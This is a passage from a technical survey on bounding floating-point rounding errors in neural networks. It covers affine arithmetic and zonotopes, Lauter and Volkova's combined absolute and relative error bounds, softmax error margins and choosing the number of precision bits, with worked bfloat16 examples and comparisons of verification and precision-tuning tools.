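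One example is x(10 − x) with x between 4 and 6. Interval arithmetic multiplies [4, 6] by [4, 6] and gets [16, 36], while the true range is [24, 25]. In affine form, the factors are 5 + ε₁ and 5 − ε₁, and their product is 25 − ε₁² because the linear terms cancel. Affine arithmetic replaces −ε₁² with a new term ε₂ that lies between −1 and 1, which gives [24, 26]. The upper bound is too high because −ε₁² is never positive.

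The rule takes a few operations per symbol, so its running time is proportional to the number of symbols, as it is for multiplication by a weight. But every product also creates a new symbol. Tighter bounds on the last term take more computation. *Programming with Numerical Uncertainties* (Darulová, 2014) obtains them by examining every pair of symbols, so one multiplication with 1,000 symbols involves about half a million pairs.

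Attention layers in language models compute many such products. They score each pair of tokens by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, both of which depend on the input. They then multiply the softmax of these scores by value vectors, which also depend on the input. For a text of 1,000 tokens, one attention head computes up to a million scores, so it can add a million error symbols even if the program merges all the product errors within each score into one symbol.

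### Rounding errors as noise symbols

The analysis program also rounds its own calculations, and the outward rounding used for intervals does not work for affine coefficients. If the program rounds the coefficient of ε₁ up or down in h₁ but not in h₂, the cancellation in h₁ − h₂ is slightly wrong. Stolfi and de Figueiredo bound the rounding errors of all the coefficients, add the bounds and make the total the coefficient of a new symbol. Because this symbol occurs in no other affine form, the program can safely round its coefficient up.

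Affine arithmetic can track the network's rounding errors in the same way. Each rounded operation gets its own noise symbol, with a bound on the rounding error as its coefficient. Darulová keeps two affine forms for each quantity, one for its range over all the inputs and one for its accumulated rounding error. The range gives the largest magnitude the operation can return, and half the gap between floating-point numbers at that magnitude bounds the new rounding error.

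In the original example, with x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, suppose the network again runs in bfloat16 on exact inputs. Bfloat16 numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart, so rounding h₁ causes an error of at most 0.0039. The largest possible h₂ is 0.7, where the numbers are half as far apart, so its error is at most 0.00195. With ρ for the rounding symbols, the errors are

- h₁: 0.0039ρ₁
- h₂: 0.00195ρ₂
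- y = h₁ − h₂: 0.0039ρ₁ − 0.00195ρ₂ + 0.0039ρ₃

The error in y is therefore at most 0.0098. The error recursion in the previous section gave a bound of 0.0693, or 0.023 when counting only the operations that introduce rounding error. The actual error for the example input in that section was 0.0078.

The improvement in this case comes from bounding each rounding error by the size of the sum, while the recursion adds up the sizes of the terms. Cancellation does not contribute, because each rounding error reaches y along only one path. The tighter bound also covers fewer execution environments than the recursion, because Darulová's analysis assumes that the machine performs the operations exactly in source-code order and never combines a multiplication and an addition into one rounded step.

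Cancellation does help when we compare two scores. Suppose the network has a second output, h₁ + h₂, which can be as large as 2.2. Bfloat16 numbers above 2 are 0.0156 apart, so the error in this score is 0.0039ρ₁ + 0.00195ρ₂ + 0.0078ρ₄. Subtracting the error in y cancels the rounding error of h₁, so the gap between the scores is off by at most 0.016. Bounding the two scores separately and adding the bounds gives 0.023. For a classifier, the error in the gap determines whether rounding can change the label.

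Unstable ReLUs weaken this tracking. If the exact input is just below zero and the computed input is just above, ReLU removes part of the error. In general, the error after a ReLU lies between zero and the error before it. A safe rule is to halve the rounding coefficients and add a new symbol whose coefficient is half the old radius. The total bound stays the same, but only half of the error can cancel later.

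Tracking rounding errors also affects the choice of line for smooth functions. Darulová found that the best-line method was numerically unstable and returned wrong results for very narrow ranges, about the size of a single rounding error. Darulová's program instead uses the slope of the function at one end of the range, which gives a slightly larger error term.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that zonotope verifiers, even with extra terms for rounding error, are not sound in general for deployed networks. It concludes that guaranteed soundness would probably take too much computation.

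### Merging symbols

Giving every rounding its own symbol makes time and memory use grow quickly. Comba and Stolfi estimate that both are proportional to m(n + m) for m operations on forms with n input symbols. For the 1.4 million roundings of the digit network, that could mean about two trillion coefficients.

ReLUs alone can add many symbols. In *Spelunking the Deep* (2022), Sharp and Jacobson consider a network with eight layers and 32 units per layer. If every unit adds a symbol, the program carries 224 extra vectors into the last layer, and the computation grows more than 200-fold.

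Programs can limit this growth by merging symbols. They add up the absolute values of several of a quantity's coefficients and attach the total to one new symbol. The quantity's range stays the same, but the program loses track of which old symbols the quantity shared with others. For example, merging all the symbols after the first layer turns h₁ into 1.5 + 0.2η₁ and h₂ into 0.5 + 0.2η₂. Nothing cancels in the subtraction, and the range of y is again [0.6, 1.4]. Interval arithmetic is the extreme case, in which the program merges all the symbols after every step.

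The usual approach is to keep the largest terms and merge the small ones. When a form has too many symbols, Darulová's program first merges terms so small that they probably come from the analysis itself. It then uses the average and standard deviation of the remaining terms to decide which others to merge. The program labels input symbols separately so that it can keep them for as long as possible.

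A variant that needs less computation keeps the input symbols for each quantity and merges the other error terms into one. The program carries these merged terms through a layer like interval radii, so they never cancel. This makes no difference in the unstable ReLU example, because ε₃ reaches y only once. But if two scores both contained h₂, full affine arithmetic would cancel ε₃ in their difference, while this variant would count it twice.

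Some rounding analyses go further and keep no shared rounding symbols. The error recursion stores one error magnitude per quantity, while Lauter and Volkova's combined affine arithmetic (CAA) stores both an absolute and a relative error bound. Despite the "affine" in CAA's name, neither method can cancel an error that two quantities share. In the example with two scores, the separate bounds would have to be added, giving 0.023 instead of 0.016. The advantage is that the memory needed per quantity stays the same however many operations the network performs.

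### Measured tightness and running time

Comba and Stolfi first tested affine arithmetic on curves and surfaces. Locating a curve on a grid took 847 function evaluations with interval arithmetic, which wrongly kept 180 empty cells, and 451 with affine arithmetic, which wrongly kept four.

Sharp and Jacobson compared the methods on small neural networks that represent three-dimensional shapes. Each network takes a point in space and returns a negative number inside the shape and a positive number outside. They tested whether each method could prove that line segments of different lengths lay entirely inside or entirely outside the shape. The table gives the longest segment length at which each method succeeded at least half the time, on shapes scaled to a sphere of radius 1.

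| Method | Segment length | Time relative to one run of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.011 | 2.4 |
| Affine, input symbols and one merged term | 0.306 | 4.7 |
| Affine, largest terms kept | 0.513 | 70.9 |
| Full affine arithmetic | 0.821 | 95.3 |

Full affine arithmetic could handle segments 75 times longer than interval arithmetic could, but took 40 times as long. The variant with one merged term gave most of the practical benefit and took only twice as long as interval arithmetic. It was also the fastest method for drawing the shapes, a task that took interval arithmetic 34 times as long. However, a line segment needs only one input symbol, while the digit network needs 784. A strict error bound would also require controlling the rounding in the bound calculations themselves, which Sharp and Jacobson did not do.

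*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) tested interval and affine bounds on image classifiers. For each box of inputs, it compared the bounds with the spread of outputs at 1,000 random points. On medium and large convolutional networks, the affine bounds were close to the sampled spread. For ordinarily trained networks, interval arithmetic often gave bounds of 0 and 1 on a probability. The difference between the two methods was smaller for networks trained to have tight interval bounds.

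More recently, Debbas and colleagues bounded the difference between a network and its quantized version. They tested ten aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. Plain zonotopes took two milliseconds on average. Constrained zonotopes gave bounds 36% narrower but took 0.38 seconds, nearly 200 times as long.

The width of the input ranges mattered much more than the choice between the two kinds of zonotope. When the ranges became about nine times wider, the average width of the plain zonotope bounds rose from 2.3 to 1,108, probably because wider inputs make more ReLUs unstable and later layers amplify the error term that each unstable ReLU adds. An older method that bounds each unit above and below by linear functions gave wider bounds than zonotopes for the narrowest inputs (8.5) but much tighter ones for the widest (435).

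## Carrying absolute and relative error bounds together

The last two sections used only absolute error bounds. These suit weighted sums, but a relative bound is often much more useful for division, which networks also use, for example in softmax. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) notes that absolute error behaves well for small values and relative error for large ones. Lauter and Volkova's combined affine arithmetic (CAA) keeps both an absolute and a relative bound for every number in the network.

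### The relative error of a sum

Suppose a program adds two numbers r and s that already have relative errors eᵣ and eₛ, and the addition itself has a relative rounding error e₀. The computed sum is

(r(1 + eᵣ) + s(1 + eₛ)) × (1 + e₀)

= (r + s) × (1 + eᵣ·r/(r + s) + eₛ·s/(r + s)) × (1 + e₀).

The fractions r/(r + s) and s/(r + s) are the amplification factors for the relative errors of r and s. If r and s have the same sign, both factors lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the inputs contribute at most the larger of their two relative errors. If the signs differ, the sum can be much smaller in magnitude than r and s, which can make the factors very large.

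If each input to 1.00 − 0.99 has a relative error of at most u/2, the subtraction magnifies those errors by factors of 1.00/0.01 = 100 and 0.99/0.01 = 99. The inputs therefore contribute up to 50u and 49.5u, and rounding the result adds up to u/2, for a relative bound of about 100u. The absolute errors are at most 0.5u and 0.495u from the inputs and 0.005u from rounding, so the absolute bound is only 1.0u.

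In bfloat16, the bound of 100u is 78%, which overstates a real loss of relative accuracy. Bfloat16 stores 1.00 exactly but rounds 0.99 to 0.98828125. Subtracting the two gives 0.01171875 instead of 0.01, a relative error of 17% and an absolute error of 0.0017.

### Division has the opposite problem

In a division, the relative errors roughly add. For 1.00/0.01, with a relative error of at most u/2 in each input, the relative bound is about 1.5u. But the quotient is 100, so the absolute bound is about 150u.

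Dividing r by s multiplies an absolute error in r by about 1/s and an absolute error in s by about r/s². When r = 1.00 and s = 0.01, these factors are 100 and 10,000.

The problem is worse when s is a range. If s can lie anywhere between 0.01 and 1, still with a relative error of at most u/2, its absolute error can reach u/2 when s is 1. A program that stores only this absolute bound must also allow for an error of u/2 when s is 0.01, so its bound for 1/s grows to about 5,100u. If the program stores the relative bound instead, it gets a relative bound of 1.5u for the quotient. Multiplying by the largest possible quotient, 100, again gives an absolute bound of 150u.

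Many analysis tools calculate a relative error bound by dividing the largest absolute error by the smallest possible result, which loses accuracy. Izycheva and Darulova (2017), in *On Sound Relative Error Bounds for Floating-Point Arithmetic*, measured this loss on 21 small functions in float64. For −x³/6, the usual method gave a relative bound of 2.5 × 10^−10, while bounding the relative error directly gave 6.7 × 10^−16, about 370,000 times smaller. The smaller bound corresponds to six relative errors of at most 1.1 × 10^−16 each, three from the rounded input, which occurs three times, and three from the rounded operations.

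The direct method bounds the relative error of the whole function by solving an optimization problem. It took 47 minutes for the 21 functions, compared with two minutes for the usual method, so it would be hard to apply to a network with a million operations. CAA instead applies a simple rule at every operation.

### The rules

For a quantity with exact value q, CAA stores two numbers D and E such that

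- computed = q + d, with |d| ≤ Du
- computed = q(1 + e), with |e| ≤ Eu.

Either bound may be infinite. Lauter and Volkova give some of the rules in full and describe the others in words. The factors below follow from the same kind of derivation as for the sum. They omit products of two errors, which are usually tiny but must be included in a sound program.

| Operation | Absolute error in an input | Relative error in an input |
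|---|---|---|
| r + s | unchanged | multiplied by r/(r + s) or s/(r + s) |
| r × s | multiplied by the other input | unchanged |
| r / s | multiplied by 1/s (for r) or r/s² (for s) | unchanged |
| √r | multiplied by 1/(2√r) | halved |
| exp(r) | becomes a relative error of about the same size | convert to an absolute error first |
| log(r) | convert to a relative error first | becomes an absolute error of about the same size |
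| tanh(r) | no larger than before | multiplied by 2.63, if below 1/4 |

Every operation also adds a relative rounding error of at most u/2. To bound this error in absolute terms, CAA multiplies u/2 by the largest magnitude the result can have.

Addition and subtraction mainly carry the absolute bound forward, while multiplication, division and square root mainly carry the relative one. The exponential turns an absolute error d into a relative error because e^(q+d) = e^q × e^d. An absolute error of 0.01 in the input changes the output by about 1%, whatever q is. For q = 20, the output is about 485 million, so the absolute error is almost 5 million. The logarithm turns a relative error r into an absolute error, since log(q(1 + r)) = log q + log(1 + r).

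These two conversions become exact if we replace relative error with relative precision, which *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* describes as the absolute value of ln(computed/exact). The exponential then turns an absolute error of 0.01 in its input into a relative precision of exactly 0.01 in its output.

The slope of tanh is never greater than 1, so tanh cannot increase an absolute error. For relative errors, Lauter and Volkova use a factor of 2.63 and require the incoming relative error to be below 1/4. In bfloat16, E must therefore be below 32.

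The factor of 2.63 is conservative. El Arar and colleagues plot the factor for very small relative errors and find that it never exceeds 1 for tanh. The same limit holds for larger errors, up to 100%, because tanh flattens as its input moves away from zero. For instance, making the input 10% larger makes the output at most 10% larger. Using 2.63 keeps the relative bound valid, but over five tanh layers it could make the bound about 126 times larger than necessary.

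The rule for tanh also assumes that the software library computes the function almost as accurately as a single rounded operation. Murray avoids this assumption by excluding tanh and sigmoid from the certification method, because their implementations introduce their own rounding errors.

### Ranges supply the factors

The amplification factors depend on the exact values of r and s, which vary from input to input. CAA therefore runs interval arithmetic alongside the error calculation and uses the worst factor that the ranges allow.

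In the original two-input network, h₁ lies in [1.3, 1.7], h₂ in [0.3, 0.7] and y = h₁ − h₂ in [0.6, 1.4]. Suppose again that the inputs are exact and that only the additions and subtractions round. Then:

- h₁ has a relative bound of 0.5u and an absolute bound of 0.5u × 1.7 = 0.85u.
- h₂ has a relative bound of 0.5u and an absolute bound of 0.5u × 0.7 = 0.35u.
- y has an absolute bound of 0.85u + 0.35u + 0.7u = 1.9u, where the last term is its own rounding error.

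In bfloat16, the absolute bound for y is about 0.015, compared with 0.023 from the error recursion (counting only the operations that can round) and 0.0098 from affine arithmetic. The affine calculation used the actual spacing of bfloat16 numbers, which limits the rounding error in h₁ to 0.0039, while CAA's rule allows 0.0066.

For the relative bound, the largest factors are 1.7/0.6 = 2.83 for h₁ and 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 for h₂. The relative bound for y is 0.5u × (2.83 + 1.17) + 0.5u = 2.5u, or about 2% in bfloat16.

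The first factor is larger than it needs to be. It combines h₁ = 1.7 in the numerator with h₁ = 1.3 in the denominator, which is the dependency problem again. Gappa, an earlier program that bounds both kinds of error and produces proofs a computer can check, avoids this by rewriting the fraction. Among the rules that Daumas and Melquiond, in *Certification of bounds on expressions involving rounded operators*, list for Gappa is

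r/(r − s) = 1/(1 − s/r).

Now r and s each occur only once. The largest value of s/r is 0.7/1.3, which gives a factor of 2.17 instead of 2.83 and reduces the relative bound for y from 2.5u to about 2.2u.

### Infinite bounds and how to recover from them

When the exact result of a subtraction can be zero, no finite relative bound exists in general. CAA then sets the relative bound to infinity and continues with the absolute one. The relative bound may become finite again later.

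This happens in the version of the network where x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.0. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.1, 0.3], so its relative bound is infinite, but its absolute bound is only 0.15u. ReLU passes the absolute bound on to h₂. The other unit, h₁, lies in [1.7, 2.1] and has an absolute bound of 1.05u.

In the last step, y = h₁ − h₂ lies in [1.4, 2.1]. The relative rule for subtraction would give an infinite bound, because h₂ has an infinite relative bound. The absolute rule gives 1.05u + 0.15u + 1.05u = 2.25u. Since y is at least 1.4, its relative error is at most 2.25u/1.4, or about 1.6u.

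Conversely, multiplying a relative bound by the largest possible size of the quantity gives an absolute bound. In the division example, this reduced the absolute bound from 5,100u to 150u. After each operation, a program can calculate each bound directly and by conversion, then keep the smaller result. Gappa also keeps several formulas for the same quantity, intersects the ranges they give, and repeats the process until it reaches its goal or no bound improves.

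Interval arithmetic can also return a range that includes zero when the true range does not, which makes the relative bound infinite. Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges can help. Izycheva and Darulova calculate a relative bound on every small range where the result cannot be zero, and report an absolute bound for the rest. In one of their examples, the relative bound is 6.7 × 10^−16 except for inputs between 0.875 and 1, where the program gives an absolute bound of 9.7 × 10^−19. The number of small ranges grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this approach is impractical for a network that takes an image.

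### What replaces each number

Lauter and Volkova apply these rules without rewriting the network's code. They replace its ordinary number type with a C++ class, a custom data type for which the programmer defines what +, ×, exp and so on do. Each number becomes an object that contains

- a unique integer label
- the floating-point value that the ordinary program would compute
- an interval containing the actual error of that value, for reference
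- an absolute error bound in units of u, possibly infinite
- a relative error bound in units of u, possibly infinite
- an interval for the values possible in exact arithmetic
- an interval for the values possible with rounding
- optionally, a lower and an upper bound, which are themselves objects of this kind.

For example, an input pixel enters the network with the range 0 to 255. The program runs the usual layers, and each operation updates all the entries. The user then reads the error bounds from the output objects.

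*TorchLean* (2026) uses a similar idea in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The same network definition works with exact real numbers, intervals, affine forms or finite-precision numbers, depending on the number type the user supplies. Proofs about Lean's built-in floating-point numbers need extra assumptions, so *TorchLean* defines its own version of float32 and proves how its operations relate to rounded real arithmetic.

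### Labels for copied numbers

The unique label handles a simple form of the dependency problem. Suppose x is between −1 and 1, and a program sets y = x and then computes z = x − y. Then z is always exactly zero. Without the label, interval arithmetic gives z a range of [−2, 2], an absolute error bound twice that of x, and an infinite relative error bound.

In CAA, copying a number copies its label, while every calculation creates a new label. Before subtracting, the program compares the two numbers' labels. If they match, it returns the range [0, 0] and sets both error bounds to zero. In their talk, Lauter and Volkova add the corresponding rule for division, which returns 1 when the labels match. Gappa has similar rules for a − a and a/a, but applies the second only after proving that a is not zero.

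The labels only identify copies of a number. For x between −1 and 1, the program still calculates the range of (x + 1) − x as [−1, 3], because x + 1 has a new label. It also doesn't account for the close relationship between x and sin x for small x. According to Lauter and Volkova, neural network code typically contains the simple case of copied numbers, for which the labels are enough.

### Comparisons in the code

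Comparisons between uncertain numbers are also difficult. If x lies in [1, 3] and y in [2, 4], these bounds don't determine whether x < y. Even for a single input, rounding can change the result of a comparison, so that the rounded and exact calculations follow different branches.

Goubault and Putot (2013), in *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations*, show that an error bound can be invalid if it ignores that the exact and computed values can take different branches. One of their examples returns x + 2 if x ≤ 2 and x otherwise. If the exact x is 2 and the computed x is slightly larger, the exact answer is 4 and the computed answer is about 2, so a tiny input error causes an output error of about 2.

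They also analyse a square root routine, adapted from industrial code, that uses one formula for inputs below 2 and another from 2 upwards. An analysis that assumes the exact and floating-point calculations take the same branch gives an error between −0.00053 and 0.00009. However, the two formulas give about 1.4375 and 1.4142 at 2, so the error can reach about 0.023 if the calculations take different branches there. Their improved analysis accounts for this and gives a valid bound of about 0.039 in either direction.

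Other comparisons are harmless, such as the one in code that returns y − x if x < y and x − y otherwise. If x and y each have an error of at most a, the exact and computed calculations can take different branches only when x and y are less than 2a apart. Goubault and Putot prove that taking the wrong branch then changes the result by at most 4a.

Titolo, introducing the analysis program PRECiSA 4.0, notes that most rounding-error tools either handle only single numbers in code without branches or loops, or do not give sufficient formal guarantees.

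Lauter and Volkova argue that the problem hardly arises inside neural networks. Layer sizes determine the number of loop repetitions, and the comparisons in pooling and softmax only find a largest or smallest value. Pooling layers shrink an image by replacing each small patch with a single number, often its maximum. Taking a maximum has no jumps. If one number has an error of at most 0.1 and another at most 0.2, their maximum has an error of at most 0.2, even if rounding changes which is larger. Some newer designs do contain jumps. In a mixture-of-experts network, for example, a small error can send a word to a different part of the network.

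The range of a maximum still causes trouble in softmax. To prevent overflow, programs commonly subtract the largest score M from every score before applying the exponential. Suppose two scores lie in [1.5, 2.5] and [1, 2]. Then M lies in [1.5, 2.5], and plain interval subtraction gives [−1, 1] and [−1.5, 0.5]. Both intervals include positive values, although neither difference can be positive because M is the maximum.

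CAA handles this by storing M with each score as an upper bound. When the program later subtracts M, CAA uses that bound to limit the differences to [−1, 0] and [−1.5, 0]. The exponentials then cannot exceed 1, while the plain intervals allowed values up to 2.7.

One comparison in a classifier can still cause a jump, when the program picks the class with the highest probability at the end. The error bound there must be small enough to guarantee that the chosen class stays the same.

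### One error term per quantity

Lauter and Volkova build on work by Putot, whose analyses with Goubault represent rounding errors as full affine forms with shared noise symbols. CAA instead combines each quantity's errors into one absolute and one relative bound, so it cannot cancel errors that two quantities share, such as the rounding error of h₁ in the earlier two-score example.

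## From an error bound to a safe number of bits

CAA gives each output an error bound of the form Du, where the analysis calculates D and the precision k determines u = 2^(1−k). If a user can tolerate an error of at most T, the smallest sufficient precision is

k = ⌈1 + log₂(D/T)⌉.

For example, Lauter and Volkova obtain an absolute bound of 1.7u for a small control network. Each extra bit halves this bound, and k = 12 is enough to keep the error below 0.001. Float16 has k = 11, which is one bit short and gives a bound of 0.0017.

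For a classifier, the natural requirement is that rounding not change the predicted class, so the tolerance T depends on the gap between the two largest outputs.

### How much error a classifier can tolerate

Suppose the winning class has probability at least p in exact arithmetic, where p > 0.5. The probabilities sum to 1, so every other class has probability at most 1 − p.

If rounding changes each probability by at most μ, the winner keeps at least p − μ and a rival reaches at most 1 − p + μ. The winner stays ahead as long as

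μ < p − 1/2.

For p = 0.60, the absolute margin is 0.1.

For relative errors, Lauter and Volkova use a margin of (2p − 1)/(2p + 1), which is 0.0909 for p = 0.60. The same formula comes from requiring p(1 − ν) > ½(1 + ν), where ν is the largest relative error. This is safe but stricter than necessary, because it allows for a rival with a probability of 0.5. If the winner has at least 0.6, a rival has at most 0.4, so it is enough that

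p(1 − ν) > (1 − p)(1 + ν).

The pν terms cancel, leaving ν < 2p − 1, or ν < 0.2 for p = 0.60. The stricter margin requires about one more bit of precision.

| p | Absolute margin | Relative margin, Lauter and Volkova | Relative margin, direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.0909 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.286 | 0.80 |

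A classifier with many classes may choose a winner whose probability p is below 0.5. In that case we also need the probability q of the runner-up. The same reasoning gives an absolute margin of (p − q)/2 and a relative margin of (p − q)/(p + q). If p = 0.30 and q = 0.10, the classifier can tolerate an absolute error of 0.1 or a relative error of 50%.

### What softmax does to the error

Most classifiers end with softmax, which turns an absolute error in the scores into a relative error in the probabilities. Let the exact scores be x₁ to xₙ, and let the computed scores be xᵢ + dᵢ, where no error dᵢ is larger than a in size. Apart from its own rounding, softmax then returns

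e^(xᵢ + dᵢ) / (e^(x₁ + d₁) + … + e^(xₙ + dₙ)).

The error multiplies the numerator by e^(dᵢ), which lies between e^(−a) and e^a. It multiplies each term of the denominator by a factor in the same range, so the whole denominator also changes by a factor in that range. In the worst case, the numerator is too large by e^a and the denominator too small by e^a. The relative error of each probability is therefore at most

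e^(2a) − 1,

which is about 2a when a is small. The number of classes does not appear in this bound.

Lauter and Volkova reach a similar result with a series expansion and get a factor of 5.5 instead of 2. Their factor is safe for score errors up to about 0.88, but for small errors it is 2.75 times larger than necessary.

For example, scores of 0.405 and 0 give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If rounding lowers the first score by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02, the probabilities become about 0.590 and 0.410, with relative errors of 1.6% and 2.4%. The direct bound is 4.1%, and the bound with the factor of 5.5 is 11%.

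This conversion is a large part of Lauter and Volkova's explanation of why networks work with so few bits. Cancellation in a weighted sum can destroy its relative accuracy, but softmax requires only a small absolute error in the scores. With their margin of 0.0909 and factor of 5.5, each score can be off by 0.0165, or about 2^−6.

The tolerance is larger still if only the class matters. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so we can compare the scores directly. If the winning class has a probability of at least 0.6 and every other class has at most 0.4, the winning score is higher than any other by at least ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405, so each score can be off by almost 0.203 without changing the class. That is about 12 times the tolerance of 0.0165, a difference of between three and four bits.

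Softmax also rounds its own operations, and the bound on this rounding error does depend on the number of classes. Adding 1,000 exponentials one after another takes 999 additions, each with a relative error of up to u/2, so the bound for the sum can reach about 500u. Adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs until one remains, takes only ten rounds and reduces the bound to about 5u. Lauter and Volkova call the analysis of this part trivial and leave it out of their derivation, but CAA accounts for these rounding errors when it runs the code.

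### The experiments

Lauter and Volkova's tool accepts networks built with Keras, a deep learning library. Frugally-deep converts the saved network into a file that C++ code can load and run. Frugally-deep uses the matrix library Eigen, which accepts custom number types such as the CAA class, but Lauter and Volkova still had to change frugally-deep heavily. The interval arithmetic comes from MPFI, a library for intervals whose endpoints can have any chosen precision.

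The user sets the input ranges and an upper limit on u. For a classifier, Lauter and Volkova run the analysis once per class, with one representative input each time. They tested three networks on a laptop:

| Network | Largest absolute bound | Largest relative bound | Analysis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.1u | 3.4u | 12 seconds per class |
| MobileNet | 22.4u | 11.5u | 4.2 hours per class |
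| Pendulum | 1.7u | none | 100 milliseconds |

Digits is the network for handwritten digits described in the first section. MobileNet is a much larger network that sorts colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels into 1,000 classes. It has 28 convolutional layers and 27 batch normalization layers, which rescale the values passed between convolutional layers.

Pendulum is the control network from the start of this section, with two dense layers and two tanh layers. It approximates a Lyapunov function, which engineers use to prove that a controller keeps a system stable, in this case an inverted pendulum. Both inputs range from −6 to 6. The output range includes zero, so no relative bound exists. The absolute bound is 0.013 at k = 8 and 0.0000002 in float32. Lauter and Volkova suggest adding the absolute bound to existing stability proofs, which ignore rounding.

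### Are 8 bits enough?

For p = 0.60, Lauter and Volkova's results table lists k = 8 as the precision that prevents misclassification in both Digits and MobileNet. At k = 8, u is 0.0078, which gives these bounds:

| Network | Type of error | Bound at k = 8 | Margin | Within margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | absolute | 0.0086 | 0.1 | yes |
| Digits | relative | 0.027 | 0.0909 | yes |
| MobileNet | absolute | 0.175 | 0.1 | no |
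| MobileNet | relative | 0.0898 | 0.0909 | yes |

Staying within either margin is enough, as long as the bound holds for every output. MobileNet's relative bound is therefore sufficient, with about 1% to spare. The absolute bound alone would require k = 9.

However, MobileNet's two bounds are hard to reconcile. A probability is never greater than 1, so a relative error of at most 11.5u in every output would also limit the absolute error to 11.5u, about half the 22.4u in the table. Perhaps the interval calculation allowed probabilities above 1, which would make the absolute bound too large, or perhaps 11.5u does not cover every output. Lauter and Volkova mention that the relative bounds for Digits were tight for the winning class but looser for the others.

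If 11.5u covers only the winning class, the bounds do not prove that 8 bits are enough for MobileNet, because the winner could fall from 0.6 to 0.546 while another class rose from 0.4 to 0.575. With k = 9, the absolute bound is 0.0875, and the predicted class is safe whether or not 11.5u covers the other classes. The 2021 talk is also inconsistent about whether 8 bits are enough. Lauter and Volkova state on an early slide that k = 8 is enough for MobileNet because of the relative bound, but on the results slide they make the claim only for Digits.

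For Digits, the paper's text gives 7 bits and its table gives 8. Solving the relative condition for k gives 7, but the table's bounds apply only for u < 2^−7, and k = 7 makes u twice that limit. Larger values of u can increase the multipliers 1.1 and 3.4, because products of rounding errors then matter more. The bounds therefore support 8 bits, assuming they also hold at u = 2^−7.

All these bounds are also surprisingly small for such long sums. The first layer of Digits adds 784 products, and the general formula for sums gives no bound for that many terms at k = 8. CAA can do better because it uses the range of each running sum. But Lauter and Volkova don't break the totals down by layer, so it is hard to check how the rounding errors of the early layers stayed so small.

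### Confidence, representative inputs and running time

The choice of k depends heavily on p, which the analysis does not provide. Lauter and Volkova suggest obtaining p from a robustness verifier, or choosing a value and accepting that some inputs will fall below it. With p = 0.51 instead of 0.60, their relative margin would require 12 bits for MobileNet instead of 8, which is more than bfloat16 or float16 has.

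No value of p above 0.5 can hold for every image. Suppose a network labels one image "cat" and another "dog", and we gradually blend the first into the second. At some point the most probable class changes. The old and new classes are tied there, so neither can have a probability above 0.5. A guarantee based on p = 0.60 can therefore apply only to a restricted set of images.

It is also unclear which images the bound for a class covers. Lauter and Volkova write that one representative per class is enough. That is true if the input ranges contain every image of the class, because the bound then holds for all of them. Letting each pixel range from 0 to 255 meets this condition, but it also includes every image of every other class. Narrower ranges around one photograph of a pumpkin may leave out other photographs of pumpkins, which can activate different units and produce larger intermediate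 values.

Running time is a practical obstacle. At 4.2 hours per class, analysing all 1,000 MobileNet classes on one laptop would take about 175 days. Lauter and Volkova found that memory allocation inside MPFI took most of the time and proposed switching to a faster interval library. A year later, they still listed the analysis time, the manual work and the need to know p among the things to improve.

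The user can avoid assuming p by checking each input separately. If every computed probability is within δ of its exact value and the top class leads every other class by more than 2δ, the exact network chooses the same class. When the lead is smaller, the user can run that input again in a higher precision. This check still needs a valid error bound δ.

### Later tools

Murray's certifier compares a proved error bound with the top class's lead in the computed scores for each input. It also requires the class to stay the same when the input changes by a given distance. In float32, allowing for rounding reduced the share of certified test images from 95.74% to 95.50% for a digit classifier. The share fell by at most about 6 percentage points on five of the six main models. On the sixth, a classifier of small colour photographs, the share fell from 46% to 19%. Using measurements from a float64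 run to tighten the bound raised the share to 33%.

The loss was large because the photographs have larger input vectors relative to the input change the classifier must withstand, and the bound on the rounding error grows with the size of the inputs. The size of the network was not the cause, since a character classifier with the same architecture lost only 1.2 points.

The certifier lost nothing at float64, but at float16 it could not certify any input for any model. Lauter and Volkova, by contrast, report that 8 bits are enough for Digits. The results are not directly comparable, because Murray's digit classifier has at least eight hidden layers and the certificate also covers changes to the input. Even so, they make it risky to assume that a proof for one small network at k = 8 will hold for others.

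Other tools choose the precision through trial runs. *Neural Network Precision Tuning Using Stochastic Arithmetic* (Ferro, Graillat and colleagues, 2022) applies the program PROMISE to four networks, including the same pendulum network. PROMISE first estimates how many digits of the output are reliable by running the code three times and randomly rounding every result up or down. It then lowers the precision of groups of variables and keeps each change that leaves enough correct digits in the output.

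This search can assign a different format to each neuron. In a digit classifier with 74 neurons, about half could use float16 for their weights and biases, regardless of how many correct digits the user requested. But the choice depends on the input. When the user requested five correct digits from a small network that computes sines, 8 of the 30 adjustable variables could use float16 for an input of 0.5, compared with 4 for an input of 2.37. The search therefore gives no guarantee for untested inputs.

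PROMISE originally chose only between float16, float32 and float64. In *Floating-point autotuning with customized precisions*, Chen, Jézéquel and Hilaire (2026) let the user set the number of exponent and significand bits, so PROMISE can also test values of k between those of the three formats. They tested it on linear solvers and other numerical programs, not on neural networks. PROMISE also cannot yet simulate hardware that stores numbers in bfloat16 but adds them in float32, which is common for networks.

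*Algorithms and data structures for automatic precision estimation of neural networks* (Netay, 2025) adds precision tracking to PyTorch. The extension, xtorch, stores a count of exact significand bits with every number in a float32 or float64 calculation. It reports the accuracy that remains after a run, and the user chooses the format. If 10 of the 24 bits in a float32 result are exact, the calculation has lost 14 bits, and a run in another format would probably lose about as many.

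On a CPU, xtorch can follow every step of a matrix multiplication because the source code is available. GPUs use closed-source routines, so xtorch has to estimate the error without seeing the steps, and the estimate can be inexact. Netay concludes that for closed-source code, no tool can combine guaranteed estimates, the original speed and exactly the original results.

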